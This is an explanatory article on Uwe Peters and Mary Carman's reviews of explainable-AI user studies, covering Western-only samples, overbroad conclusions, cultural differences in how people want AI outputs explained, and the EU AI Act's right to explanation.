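# Uwe Peters and Mary Carman on cultural bias and Western samples in explainable AI research

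## Explainable AI, its user studies and the question Peters and Carman asked

Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) develop methods for making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. They often test these methods in user studies, which measure how far people understand or trust an AI system's explanations, or how highly they rate them. The philosophers Uwe Peters and Mary Carman reviewed the user studies published between January 2012 and July 2022 and found two practices they considered unsound. In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023), they report that most of 220 papers did not justify their sample size, and that most nonetheless stated results about users or people in general. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024), they ask where the participants came from. About half of the 206 papers they reviewed did not report this.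 Of those that did, four in five had tested only Westerners, and seven in ten drew conclusions that extended well beyond the people tested.

In the 2024 paper, Peters and Carman also draw on psychology to argue that common XAI designs suit Western users better than many others. These designs explain an output by what goes on inside the AI, while other users may look for rules, roles or circumstances instead. Both reviews start from the same database search of July 2022, so they cover much the same literature and cannot count as independent confirmation of each other.

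Peters, who works at Utrecht University, had already written about how scientists in other fields tend to generalize too far. Carman teaches philosophy at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. In 2021 she and the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman asked whether AI researchers in Africa should adopt a "principle of explicability", which requires AI decisions to be intelligible, given the continent's history of values imposed from outside. They thought the principle could help. But in a popular article, *Should we trust machines?*, Carman and Rosman argued that inclusion has to begin earlier, when people decide what counts as ethical AI. In their 2024 paper, Peters and Carman raise a similar worry about who decided what a good explanation looks like.

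### Opaque models and the explanations people attach to them

A neural network computes an output from its inputs using a very large number of numerical weights, which an automatic training process has adjusted. Engineers can inspect every weight without finding one they can interpret as a reason for the output. Researchers call such a system opaque, meaning that its workings are too complex for even its developers to understand fully.

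Some models do not have this problem. Suppose a bank decides on loans with a logistic regression, a formula that adds up a few weighted facts about the applicant and converts the total, z, into a probability of repayment:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose each missed payment lowers z by 0.8, and an applicant with three missed payments ends up at z = −1. The formula gives a repayment probability of about 27%, and the bank refuses the loan. Without the missed payments, z would have been 1.4 and the probability about 80%. Anyone with the formula can do this calculation, and it explains the refusal. A short decision tree, such as one that refuses applicants with more than two missed payments, works in the same way. XAI researchers call both kinds of model transparent.

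If the bank uses a large neural network instead, nobody can read the reason for a refusal off the network's weights. A separate method can produce an explanation after training, which is called a post-hoc explanation. Some of these methods examine the model's internals. Others treat the model as a sealed box and study how its outputs change with its inputs. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, is a sealed-box method. It generates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula to the results near the real file. The formula's weights then serve as importance scores for factors such as missed payments and income.

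Importance scores give a post-hoc explanation in numbers. A feature report gives the same kind of information in words, such as "the model gave most weight to your three missed payments". For images, a saliency map shades the regions that most affected the output, such as the patch of an X-ray behind a diagnosis. Any of these can be local, explaining one decision, or global, describing the model's behaviour as a whole.

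A post-hoc explanation is an estimate and can misdescribe the model. For this reason, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use transparent models instead of opaque ones. According to Peters and Carman, however, post-hoc methods dominate the design of explanations for lay users.

### What a user study tests

Researchers can check whether an explanation is faithful to the model by technical means, but they need to study people to find out whether it explains anything to them. In a typical study, researchers recruit participants, often through a crowdsourcing website such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, show them AI outputs with one or more kinds of explanation, and record their responses. Some studies analyse ratings and test scores statistically, while others analyse interviews or free comments.

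Developers and regulators generalize the result of a user study beyond its participants. If a few dozen people recruited online understood the refusal notices, the developer infers that customers will too. Many ethical frameworks for AI require explainability, and as Peters and Carman point out, someone can cite a good result as evidence that a system meets this requirement, which helps the system become more widely used.

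Most XAI papers report no tests on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 of them contained terms that suggested tests on people. The team read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, reported some kind of human evaluation.

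That figure is probably too low. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it missed papers that mentioned their participants only in the main text. It also required "human" or "user" to appear close before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview", and "study" was not on the list. It would therefore have missed an abstract whose only reference to user testing was "a user study with 40 participants". Peters and Carman, whose search terms did include "user study", had found 220 papers with such studies by mid-2022. An earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, looked at 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that about one in five had evaluated their methods with users. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise their share only to 7%. The true share is unclear, but most researchers do not test their methods on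 people, and Peters and Carman's criticism applies to the minority who do.

The existing studies vary widely in quality. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many used students when the intended users were doctors or pilots, and in some, participants answered little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they found the output explainable.

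### From the people tested to everyone else

Peters and Carman's criticism depends on distinguishing three groups of people. For example, a lender might test its refusal notices on 200 American adults from a crowdsourcing site, then use the notices in every country where it does business.

- The sample is the people tested, here the 200.
- The study population is the people whom the researchers could have recruited, here the eligible American adults on the site.
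- The target population is the people to whom the results are meant to apply, here everyone who may one day receive a refusal, in Ohio or in Nairobi.

Statistics can justify extending a result from the sample to the study population, if the sample is large enough and fairly selected, but not to borrowers in Nairobi. For that, the researchers need some reason to think that borrowers there resemble American ones in whatever makes a notice understandable, and the two groups may differ. According to an article from the Carnegie Endowment, where people mostly pay in cash, a credit-scoring system's explanations may be irrelevant or incomprehensible to them. This obstacle comes from how people handle money and could exist even without any psychological differences.

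Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan introduced the acronym WEIRD in 2010, in *The weirdest people in the world?*, for people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. They argued that researchers routinely made claims about human psychology from WEIRD samples alone, and that these people are unusual by world standards on many measures. WEIRD people make up about 12% of the world's population. The label is crude because it sorts whole countries into two groups, and Peters and Carman use it with that caveat.

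Before Peters and Carman, Linxen and colleagues had counted WEIRD samples in research on how people use computers (2021), and Seaborn and colleagues had done the same for research on how people deal with robots (2023). In 2022, Okolo and colleagues searched for XAI research that involved communities in the Global South and found three papers. Peters and Carman object to stopping at such counts because a purely Western sample is not in itself a mistake. If a team tests Americans, reports what those participants preferred, and leaves other populations to later work, its sample is not a flaw, even if people elsewhere want something quite different.

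Peters and Carman object to researchers extending their results from the people tested to everyone without support. They call this a hasty generalization, meaning a conclusion broader than the evidence and justification given for it. A researcher can avoid this by limiting the conclusion or by arguing that the untested populations are similar in the respect that matters. A hasty generalization may still be true. A claim about "users" from an all-American sample might also hold in Seoul, but the paper gives readers no grounds for believing it. Because the fault lies in the step from sample to conclusion, the 2024 review had to record both whom each paper had tested and how broadly it stated its results.

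The 2023 review applies the same reasoning to sample size. Researchers who test a prototype on twelve people to get quick feedback don't need to justify that number in detail unless they draw conclusions about users in general.

### Trust and the right to an explanation

Peters and Carman regard this as a practical problem. In an article for general readers, *Understanding AI outputs* (2024), Carman and Peters argue that people who get an unsatisfying explanation of a high-stakes decision, such as a medical diagnosis, will tend to distrust the decision even when it is accurate and useful to them. If developers tune explanations to one population, others may turn down help that would have served them. This prediction is plausible, but both of their papers are literature reviews, and neither measured anyone's trust.

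Their other practical reason is the "right to explanation" in the European Union's AI Act, which Carman and Peters describe as a right of citizens to an explanation of AI decisions that affect their other rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the right belongs to any affected person, citizen or not. They can claim it from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, so a refused loan applicant would turn to the bank and not to the software firm. But the right covers only decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, and only where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can also make exceptions, and the right applies only where EU law does not already provide the same one.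 The bank example is a fair one, since Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) lists loan assessment among the high-risk uses.

The *Article 86* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the day the right in Article 86 took effect. In June 2026, however, the EU adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the Future of Privacy Forum shows that these postpone the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. The amended list of start dates, in the official text on EUR-Lex, does not postpone Article 86. The right therefore formally applies in late 2026, but the rules that decide which systems it covers do not yet apply. A refused applicant who invoked it today would probably meet the objection that no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk yet. The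 amendments also largely exempt high-risk systems already on the market before December 2027, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

Where the right applies, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. That wording does not require a saliency map or a table of importance scores, and it sets no test for whether an explanation is meaningful to the person who receives it. A bank could cite a user study as evidence that its explanations are meaningful. But its applicants will include many people who grew up outside the West or in families that did, and the results of a study of one cultural group apply to them only if people from different cultures want much the same thing from an explanation.

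## Do people in different cultures want different explanations?

Peters and Carman think that people in different cultures often want different explanations. Their evidence comes from studies of how people explain each other's behaviour. Western participants tended to cite something about the person, while Indian, Chinese and Korean participants more often cited the person's circumstances. Psychologists have found this difference in several countries, although it varies with the topic and the people tested. It is much less certain that the difference applies to explanations of AI outputs, but if it does, the most common XAI designs suit Western users best.

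### From a red light to a flu diagnosis

Carman and Peters illustrate the idea with a driver who stops at a red light. One explanation is that the driver believed the light was red and did not want to break the traffic rules. This is internalist because it cites what is going on in the driver's head. Another explanation is that the light was red and the rules require drivers to stop. This is externalist because it cites something outside the driver, in this case a rule. Both explanations can be true of the same driver, and people may differ in which one they find natural.

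The same contrast applies to an AI that diagnoses flu from a fever, a sore throat and a headache. An internalist explanation lists the symptoms and adds that "the classifier thinks you have flu". An externalist one lists the same symptoms but attributes the output to the classifier's "training on diagnostic inclusion criteria", the medical rules for what counts as flu. In their 2024 paper, Peters and Carman rewrite four explanations from published user studies in this way. One came from Wiski, a system that recommends exercises to learners and explained a choice with the words "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise". The externalist version instead cites how well the exercise had matched other users at the same level.

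Their argument has four steps:

1. Most explanations designed for lay users cite factors inside the AI, often in mental terms such as "thinks", "knows" or "is confident".
2. XAI researchers defend this on the ground that people explain human behaviour by beliefs and desires, and so expect such explanations and understand them easily.
3. Psychologists have found that people explain behaviour this way more in individualist cultures, where they mostly see the self as independent of others, than in collectivist cultures, where they see it as bound up with others.
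4. The usual designs are therefore likely to suit people from individualist cultures, which are mostly Western, better than people from collectivist ones.

Peters and Carman make an exception for programmers and other experts, who need to see a system's internals to fix it. They acknowledge that their conclusion is a prediction. As far as they knew, nobody had tested whether people from the two kinds of culture respond differently to the two kinds of output.

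Part of the argument would hold even if the prediction were wrong. Researchers who justify a design by how "people" explain behaviour need evidence about people outside the West, and according to Peters and Carman, the researchers who gave this justification had not considered whether people there explain behaviour differently.

### Personality and circumstances

In 1984, the psychologist Joan Miller compared Americans and Indians. According to Goethe-Institut's *The Fundamental Error of Lee Ross*, she asked Protestants in Chicago and Hindus in Mysore to recall misconduct they had witnessed and explain why the person did it. One American said a colleague had stolen an idea out of selfishness. An Indian participant had paid a worker in advance for a job the worker never did, and attributed the failure to the worker's precarious finances.

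In the American group, 45% of the explanations cited the wrongdoer's personality and 15% the context, compared with 15% and 32% in the Indian group. The rest fit neither category. The difference grew with age. American children between 8 and 11 cited personality in 13% of their explanations, and 15-year-olds in 30%, which suggests that they had learned the habit. These gaps are large, but the study compared one religious group in one city with another, and the figures cover only explanations of misconduct.

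In *Culture and Cause*, Morris and Peng (1994) looked for the same difference between Americans and Chinese in how students perceived the causes of events, how newspapers explained crimes, and how much weight survey respondents gave to personal dispositions and to circumstances. When covering the same crimes, English-language newspapers put more emphasis on the criminal's character, and Chinese-language newspapers put more on the situation. The students' answers differed for social events but not for physical ones, which matters when explaining a machine.

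Later results were mixed. *News reporting in the West and the East* compares the *New York Times* with the Japanese daily *Yomiuri Shimbun* and reports a difference in how the two newspapers explained crimes by adults, but none for youth crime or media scandals. Psychologists in Taiwan repeated the student comparison, using participants who had grown up and stayed there, and could not reproduce the Chinese preference for situational explanations.

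Miller's study and the newspaper comparisons recorded the explanations people gave, whereas a user of an AI system receives one. Someone who usually explains behaviour by circumstances might still accept a short explanation from someone else that cites motives. A study by Choi and colleagues (2003) is closer to the user's position. Peters and Carman report that its Korean participants preferred to have more contextual information than Americans did when they explained behaviour.

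In the much larger *Many Labs 2* project (2018), Klein and colleagues repeated 28 psychological studies with 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories, and found little difference between WEIRD and less WEIRD samples. This gives some reason not to assume that a Western result will fail elsewhere merely because the culture is different. But it does not refute Miller or Morris and Peng, because only a few of the 28 studies were about how people explain behaviour or sort objects. Peters and Carman cite the project as evidence that Western countries are mostly individualist, and as one of several sources for cultural differences in thinking, but they do not discuss its main result.

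### Detail, directness and similarity

Peters and Carman list other cultural differences that could affect how people respond to an AI explanation. In one experiment, Malaysian participants preferred more detailed explanations of ambiguous situations, while Americans preferred simpler ones. Several studies found that East Asian participants preferred indirect advice, such as that drinking water may relieve a headache, while Westerners preferred to be told directly to drink water. Layout may also matter, since Japanese participants remembered more of the contextual information on a website than Americans did and located it more quickly.

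The list also includes a difference in how people think about objects in general. In *Culture and Systems of Thought*, Nisbett, Peng and colleagues (2001) describe East Asians as holistic thinkers, who attend to the whole scene and look for causes there, and Westerners as more analytic thinkers, who concentrate on the object, assign it to a category and apply rules to it. Peters and Carman suggest that analytic thinkers may prefer explanations that state a rule, while holistic thinkers may prefer ones that cite similar examples.

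This complicates their main argument. One of their externalist rewrites explains an output as required by "classification rules," and they expect such explanations to appeal more to people from collectivist cultures. But if East Asians rely less on rules when they classify things, this version might appeal more to Westerners. One of the internalist originals refers to past cases "deemed similar," which should suit a holistic thinker. Peters and Carman could rightly reply that social rules, such as traffic laws, differ from rules for sorting objects, but the rewrite refers to rules for sorting. So even if every finding on the list is correct, it is hard to predict from the psychology which of these two explanations a Korean user would prefer.

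### Are importance scores internal?

In this argument, "internal" covers traits as well as desires and beliefs. Lillard, in *Other Folks' Theories of Mind and Behavior* (1997), pointed out that research on how people explain behaviour had mostly compared traits with situations. Nobody knew how often people in different cultures used other kinds of explanation. She gives the example of a woman who jiggles her leg. We might say that she is a nervous person (a trait), that she is about to give a speech (the situation), or that she wants to lose weight and thinks jiggling will help (a desire and a belief).

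An output such as "the classifier thinks you have flu" resembles the explanation by belief. Miller's Indian participants mentioned character less often than the Americans did, but this does not show that they mentioned beliefs and desires less often. Lillard adds that an explanation by situation often also implies something about the person. For example, the worker's money troubles explain the broken promise only if we assume that the worker wanted the money.

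Some evidence concerns talk of minds in particular. Lillard discusses the Ilongot of the Philippines, a group of about 3,500 people when the anthropologist Michelle Rosaldo studied them in the 1960s and 1970s. They took little interest in people's inner lives and paid more attention to social relations. The closest word they had to "mind" also covered health, fertility and life energy, and they applied it to plants. Peters and Carman cite similar reports from the Pacific, where many people are expected not to speculate aloud about what others think. These cases support their doubts about "the classifier thinks" more directly than Miller's percentages do. But they come from ethnographies of particular societies, so they are weak evidence for predictions about most people in India or China.

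The difficulty is greater with importance scores and feature reports, many of which contain no mental language. If a bank tells an applicant that three missed payments counted most against them, it is citing a fact about the applicant, which lies outside the AI. A psychologist who treated the AI as the agent refusing the loan could reasonably call this a situational explanation.

Peters and Carman nonetheless count it as internalist. In reviewing the 206 papers, they used this label for any explanation meant to capture a model's internal decision parameters, such as the importance of individual features. They used "externalist" for explanations that cited context, norms or social circumstances, and for systems that let users interact with the explanation, for instance by asking follow-up questions.

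| What the paper did | Papers out of 206 | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Focused on internalist explanations | 183 | 88.8% |
| Treated external factors, including interaction with the user, as relevant | 30 | 14.6% |
| Considered social rules, contexts or social functions | 7 | 3.4% |
| Compared people's responses to internalist and externalist outputs | 0 | 0% |

The 88.8% figure shows how strongly researchers concentrated on what models compute. It does not show that nine in ten papers tested explanations in terms of beliefs and desires, and only the papers that did so rely on the habit that Peters and Carman say varies by culture. The bottom two rows support their case better. However one classifies importance scores, hardly any researchers considered social rules or roles, and none asked whether people would respond to them differently.

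The externalist rewrites have a similar problem. A classifier's rules are part of the classifier, and its training is part of its history. In the flu example, the externalist version also drops the word "thinks" and mentions medical criteria. If Indian patients preferred it, they might dislike talk of thinking machines, or they might trust a diagnosis more when it refers to accepted medical standards, as many Americans might too. A researcher would have to change one element at a time to distinguish these explanations.

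It is also unclear whether people treat an AI output as behaviour. Morris and Peng found their cultural difference for social events but not for physical ones. People may see a diagnosis from a chatbot that talks like a doctor as a social event, but they may not see a shaded X-ray that way. Peters and Carman cite Van Brummelen and colleagues (2022), who found that participants from non-WEIRD countries stressed that a virtual agent was artificial, while those from WEIRD countries stressed how human it seemed. If that pattern is general, people in collectivist cultures may not explain AI outputs the way they explain human behaviour. They might still find "the classifier thinks" unsatisfying because it describes a machine as a person, but an explanation in terms of social roles would not help.

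### Countries and the people in them

Any claim about "collectivist users" risks becoming a stereotype. Miller's results show why a developer should not choose explanations by country. About one in seven Indian explanations cited personality, and a similar share of American ones cited context. A system that gave every user in India an externalist explanation would be wrong about many of them, and choosing by country would work no better for a recent migrant to Chicago.

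Peters and Carman raise this objection themselves. They accept that countries are mixed and that the two labels may not be the best way to describe cultural differences in explanation. They use the labels because they find them useful for interpreting results and think they capture real, if fluid, differences between some members of these populations. They also suggest that XAI researchers might drop the labels and ask when users from different backgrounds are satisfied with the same explanation, when they want different ones, and whether the answer depends on the application.

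This reply is reasonable, and it makes the argument more modest. Without the labels, the argument is only that users' backgrounds may affect what they want from an explanation and that researchers should check. Developers can no longer use it to decide which explanation to give to whom. The claim that current designs favour the West still depends on the two broad groups and on evidence that they respond differently to AI.

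### Experiments with AI explanations

Kopecka, Such and Luck, in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition* (2024), tested people's thinking styles instead of comparing countries. They asked 468 people in the UK to rate the usefulness of explanations of 28 actions by a household robot from 1 to 7. Each explanation gave the robot's belief, its goal or both, or only restated the action. Participants found the combination of belief and goal most useful overall. Their ratings of some types of explanation were affected by whether they thought of causes as lying in the actor or in the actor's interaction with its surroundings.

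In an earlier study, Kopecka and her coauthors found that holistic thinkers preferred to hear the robot's goal and analytic thinkers its belief. Since Nisbett and colleagues describe East Asians as more holistic, this might indicate a cultural difference. But the difference would be between two kinds of explanation that the researchers treat as mental, and neither kind cites a social rule or role. Their materials also show how hard it is to separate beliefs from context. When the robot cooked a meal, they counted the explanation that it was close to a usual mealtime as a belief, though the sentence mentions no belief and someone else could easily classify it as context. The UK survey is part of a wider cross-cultural project, but on its own it cannot show differences between countries.

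Said, Kang and Potinteu came closer to testing the prediction in *The Influence of Content and Explainability*. They used quotas to recruit 297 people in Germany and South Korea, who evaluated ExplainitAI, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. The researchers varied how the chatbot provided contextual information. The Koreans trusted the chatbot more than the Germans did, reported better experiences with it and were more likely to see AI as an opportunity. Participants trusted it less on contested topics such as migration than on health or entertainment. The effect of the contextual information depended on the combination of country and topic, so culture made some difference to how people responded to an explanation.

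That result fits the general view that explanations work differently across cultures. It does not establish that Koreans want externalist explanations, because the experiment did not compare explanations that cite internal factors with ones that cite rules or roles. The Koreans' greater trust does not help show which kind they want, because people can trust a system more and still have the same preferences about its explanations.

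*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 829 people from the United States, Germany, Australia and China imagined a medical, financial or educational setting and made 11 choices between pairs of AI systems with different traits. This design can show which ethical principles people put first, but not whether they would rather read about a classifier's thoughts or about diagnostic criteria.

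Preferences also vary for reasons other than culture. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) reports that participants generally preferred complete explanations to selective ones, which give only some of the reasons. They favoured selective explanations mainly in less professional settings. Demographics and mental effort mattered too. So if a Malaysian sample wanted more detail than an American one, researchers would need to know whether both groups had pictured the same kind of situation.

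Direct evidence on what people in different cultures want from AI was still scarce in mid-2026, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026). The few studies that asked about preferences found meaningful cultural variation, but most research measured attitudes and trust. In one study of attitudes, age, gender and education were strongly linked to positive views of AI, and national culture played a smaller part. Peters and Carman asked for a test that gives people from two cultures an internalist and an externalist version of the same output, but none of the experiments above did this.

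Anyone who runs a study comparing cultures will also have to account for differences in experience with technology. In *Towards a Praxis for Intercultural Ethics in Explainable AI* (2023), the computer scientist Chinasa Okolo examines how culture affects people's use of technology and what makes it hard to explain technical concepts such as AI. If farmers in India and office workers in Ohio disagreed about an explanation, the reason might be their ideas about behaviour, or that only one group had used such software before.

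## Who was tested and how broadly results were stated: the 2024 review

User studies can show whether people in different cultures want different explanations only if researchers test people from more than one culture. In their 2024 paper, Peters and Carman counted how many studies had done this.

### Finding and coding the papers

In July 2022, Peters and Carman searched the databases Scopus, Web of Science and arXiv for papers that combined one of 15 terms for explainable AI with a word such as "end user" or "consumer". The search returned 2,523 results, including 535 duplicates. After reading titles and abstracts, they excluded 1,796 of the remaining 1,988, mostly because these papers presented a technical method or a theoretical argument. That left 192, and they found 14 more by following citations. Each of the 206 papers reported a study in which at least six people responded to explanations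 of AI decisions. Nearly 95% had appeared since 2019.

The two researchers classified every paper independently. They noted the country or region of the sample, whether the authors showed any awareness that culture might limit their results, and how broadly they stated their conclusions. To measure how well their labels matched, they used Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

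κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Peters and Carman's kappas ranged from .71 to .90. Because the breadth of a conclusion is partly a matter of judgement, they also asked two researchers who knew nothing about the project to classify a quarter of the data again using the same criteria. These researchers' kappas with the original labels were .66 and .74. If about 70% of papers were unrestricted in both sets of labels, chance agreement would be 58%, and the two researchers would have matched the original labels on roughly 86% and 89% of papers, disagreeing on about one in eight on average.

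Peters and Carman counted a paper as restricted if its authors limited all their claims to the sample or study population, for instance by writing "our participants" or "some European users", or by using the past tense. They counted it as unrestricted if even one sentence suggested that a result held for users, people or humans in general. For example, van der Waa and colleagues wrote in 2018 that "human users tend to favor explanations about policy rather than about single actions". Peters and Carman suggest "participants tended to favor" as the restricted wording.

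That rewrite changes both the noun and the tense, but two of the others change only the tense. In one, "users are more interested in solutions to errors" becomes "users were more interested". Few readers would take the first as a claim about all people and the second as a report on one sample, especially since both begin with "Our pilot study revealed". The 70% figure reported below therefore includes some papers counted only for using a present-tense verb, as well as papers that made sweeping claims about people.

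Peters and Carman defend the one-sentence rule by arguing that authors revise a manuscript several times. If a broad sentence survives, the authors presumably think their evidence supports it. Peters had used similar coding before. In 2023, he and Lemeire found that around 70% of 170 experimental philosophy papers stated a finding as a generic, a general statement with no quantity attached, such as "users prefer X".

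The theory behind this work comes from *Generalization bias in science* (2022), in which Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue that scientists generalize automatically by default and often go beyond their evidence without meaning to. This fits poorly with the defence of the one-sentence rule. If broad wording slips in automatically, a sentence that survives revision may be an oversight, and is weak evidence of what the authors believe. In a 2025 paper with Benjamin Chin-Yee, Peters looked for the same bias in large language models' summaries of research.

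### Samples and conclusions

Peters and Carman found no sign in 193 of the 206 papers (93.7%) that the authors had considered cultural differences in how people respond to AI explanations. These papers also gave no argument or evidence that people everywhere need the same kind of explanation. In 99 papers (48.1%), the authors did not report their participants' country or region. Of the other 107, 53 had participants from the United States, 13 from the United Kingdom, 12 from Germany, five from China and four from India. One listed "Africa" without naming a country.

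Peters and Carman analysed the breadth of conclusions only in these 107 papers, because a sample of unknown origin might have been diverse enough to support a broad claim. They found unrestricted conclusions in 75 of them (70.1%).

| Sample | Restricted | Unrestricted | Total | Share of the 107 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Only WEIRD | 24 | 63 | 87 | 81.3% |
| Mixed | 4 | 7 | 11 | 10.3% |
| Only non-WEIRD | 4 | 5 | 9 | 8.4% |
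| Total | 32 | 75 | 107 | 100% |

Unrestricted conclusions were slightly less common in papers with mixed samples (64%) than in papers with only WEIRD samples (72%), although they should be most common with mixed samples if researchers matched their claims to their samples. The differences between the three groups were not significant (chi-squared test, p = 0.51). The number of countries or regions sampled also did not differ significantly between papers with restricted and unrestricted conclusions (p = 0.59).

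With only 11 mixed papers, the first test could hardly have found a link. Even if ten of the 11 had drawn unrestricted conclusions, compared with 68 of the other 96 papers (91% against 71%), a chi-squared test would still give a p-value of about 0.16. The second test had a similar problem, since 82 of the 107 papers named just one country or region. Neither result shows that researchers ignore the diversity of their samples when they generalize. The plain count is better evidence, since 68 of the 75 papers with unrestricted conclusions had tested only WEIRD or only non-WEIRD people.

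Five of the nine papers with only non-WEIRD samples also stated unrestricted conclusions. Nine papers are too few to compare rates, but they suggest that overgeneralizing is not limited to researchers who study Westerners. The bias toward the West may come mainly from which people researchers test.

### From 107 papers to 206

Peters and Carman write in their abstract that most studies "sampled only Western populations, but drew conclusions about human-XAI interactions more generally". However, the 81.3% and 70.1% figures are shares of the 107 papers that gave a location. The 87 papers with only WEIRD samples make up 42% of all 206. If the other 99 had also tested only Westerners, the share would be 90%, so the true share is between 42% and 90%.

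The share of the 206 papers with purely Western samples is probably well above half, since a majority requires only 17 of those 99 papers to have had one. This is likely because three in ten of the 206 used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where about 80% of workers are in the United States, according to research that Peters and Carman cite. *How WEIRD is CHI?* (Linxen, Sturm and colleagues, 2021), a study of papers from the leading conference on human-computer interaction, also found that authors rarely named the country when readers could assume it was the United States.

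The second half of the abstract's claim is less secure. Only 63 of the 206 papers (31%) demonstrably combined a purely WEIRD sample with an unrestricted conclusion. For a majority, 41 of the 99 papers that gave no location would have to do the same. Among the papers that gave a location, 59% did both, so the claim is true if the rest were similar. That is a reasonable guess, but the abstract does not mention that its claim depends on it.

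The abstract also says that most studies did not consider cultural variation. Peters and Carman do not report how many papers had all three faults, but the number must be at least 50, or 24%, because only 13 of the 206 showed any awareness of cultural variation.

Peters and Carman also acknowledge that they searched only for papers in English, and that the boom in Chinese AI research might do much to offset the bias they found. They reply that most scientific studies now appear in English. This is a good reason to care about the English literature, but we still don't know what a count of Chinese papers would show.

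Peters and Carman also used a participant's country as a proxy for culture, which hides migrants and minorities. They defend this choice by saying that the papers they reviewed seldom gave any other information about culture, and that in earlier research, groupings such as ethnicity explained little beyond what nationality did.

### Counts from neighbouring fields

Peters and Carman suggest that the sampling problem may be worse in XAI than in research on how people use computers or deal with robots, where they say 73–75% of papers tested only WEIRD people. But the 73%, from Linxen and colleagues, is a share of participant samples rather than papers, and one paper can contribute several samples. The 75%, from Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra's *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023), is the share of studies, again rather than papers, that took place in Western countries.

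The closest comparison is *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI. It found that 84% relied exclusively on Western participants and 63% exclusively on participants in the United States. Many of these papers reused existing datasets, such as a file of German credit records, so the comparison with user studies is inexact. *How WEIRD is Usable Privacy and Security Research?* (2023) reports a similar share for another neighbouring field.

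| Field | What was counted | Number with a known location | Western share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| XAI user studies | Papers | 107 | 81.3% |
| Human-computer interaction | Participant samples | 1,507 | 73.1% |
| Human-robot interaction | Studies | 272 | 74.6% |
| Fairness and transparency in AI | Papers | 128 | 84% |
| Privacy and security | Participant samples | 791 | 78.9% |

These figures do not establish that XAI research is worse than neighbouring fields, and XAI papers reported locations more often. About 52% of them gave a location, compared with only a third of the robot studies and 39% of the papers reviewed by Linxen and colleagues, even though that team also inferred locations from details such as "local university".

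Computing research need not rely heavily on Western samples. *WEIRD ICWSM* (2024) examines papers from a social computing conference, and *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) reports that 37% of them used only Western data. The share of non-Western samples can also change quickly. Linxen and colleagues found that it rose from 16% to 30% between 2016 and 2020. In privacy and security research, it fell slightly, from 25% to 21%, between 2017 and 2021.

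Participants outside the West may still resemble Western ones in other ways. Seaborn and colleagues found no significant difference between Western and non-Western countries in how often studies used highly educated participants. For example, a sample of students in Seoul would increase the number of countries studied but would not include people with little schooling.

Okolo, Dell and Vashistha (2022), in *Making AI Explainable in the Global South*, found 16 XAI papers on poorer regions, mainly about India, with little work on Africa or Latin America. Thirteen applied a technical method to at least partly local data. Only three involved people, and only one team tried to deploy its system with its intended users.

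A newer review, *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues, 2024), covered 158 user studies of explanations for recommendations made by recommender systems, which suggest things such as films or products. In 74 of the studies, the researchers reported where participants lived. Participants came from the United States in 24 studies and from China, the second most common country, in six. Of the 7,646 participants whose country the reviewers could identify, 44% were in the United States. Only one of the 158 studies analysed whether location affected people's responses, and its results suggested that location affected trust. The studies appeared between 2017 and 2022, so they provide little evidence of what has happened since Peters and Carman's search.

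*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) reviews studies of people's trust in humanlike agents and lists 16 with American participants, 15 conducted in Europe and 12 in Asia. The spread is more even, but these studies concern how an agent's eeriness affects trust, so they support few conclusions about XAI sampling.

### What earlier reviewers noticed

Peters and Carman also asked whether earlier reviewers of XAI user studies had noticed these problems. In September 2022 they searched the same databases for literature reviews and kept 34. Twenty-eight of the reviews did not mention that culture might affect what people need from an explanation. The other six mentioned culture briefly, and only two of these named a relevant difference, one concerning simple and complex explanations and the other personalized ones.

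WEIRD sampling received even less attention. Two reviews noted that reporting users' cultural, national or regional background matters, but neither included a count of Western samples. Zerilli and colleagues (2022) warned in their review that perhaps the greatest challenge was "resisting the urge to overgeneralize experimental results". Peters and Carman point out that the same review contains a broad claim about when "people" distrust automated aids.

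Of the 34 reviews, 28 contained unrestricted conclusions, such as "Humans lose trust in the explanation when soundness is low." A reviewer who has read dozens of experiments has a better basis for such a claim than a team that ran one, unless nearly all the experiments tested Westerners. Peters and Carman did not trace each claim back to the samples behind it, so the figure does not show how often the broad wording was wrong.

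### Were the generalizations hasty?

Peters and Carman accept that culture may make no difference to a particular result. But they argue that researchers who assume this should say so in the paper, because readers need to know a conclusion's assumptions to assess it or repeat the study. More than 90% of the papers gave no sign of this reasoning, and papers with broader claims did not have more diverse samples. They conclude that most of the papers contained hasty generalizations.

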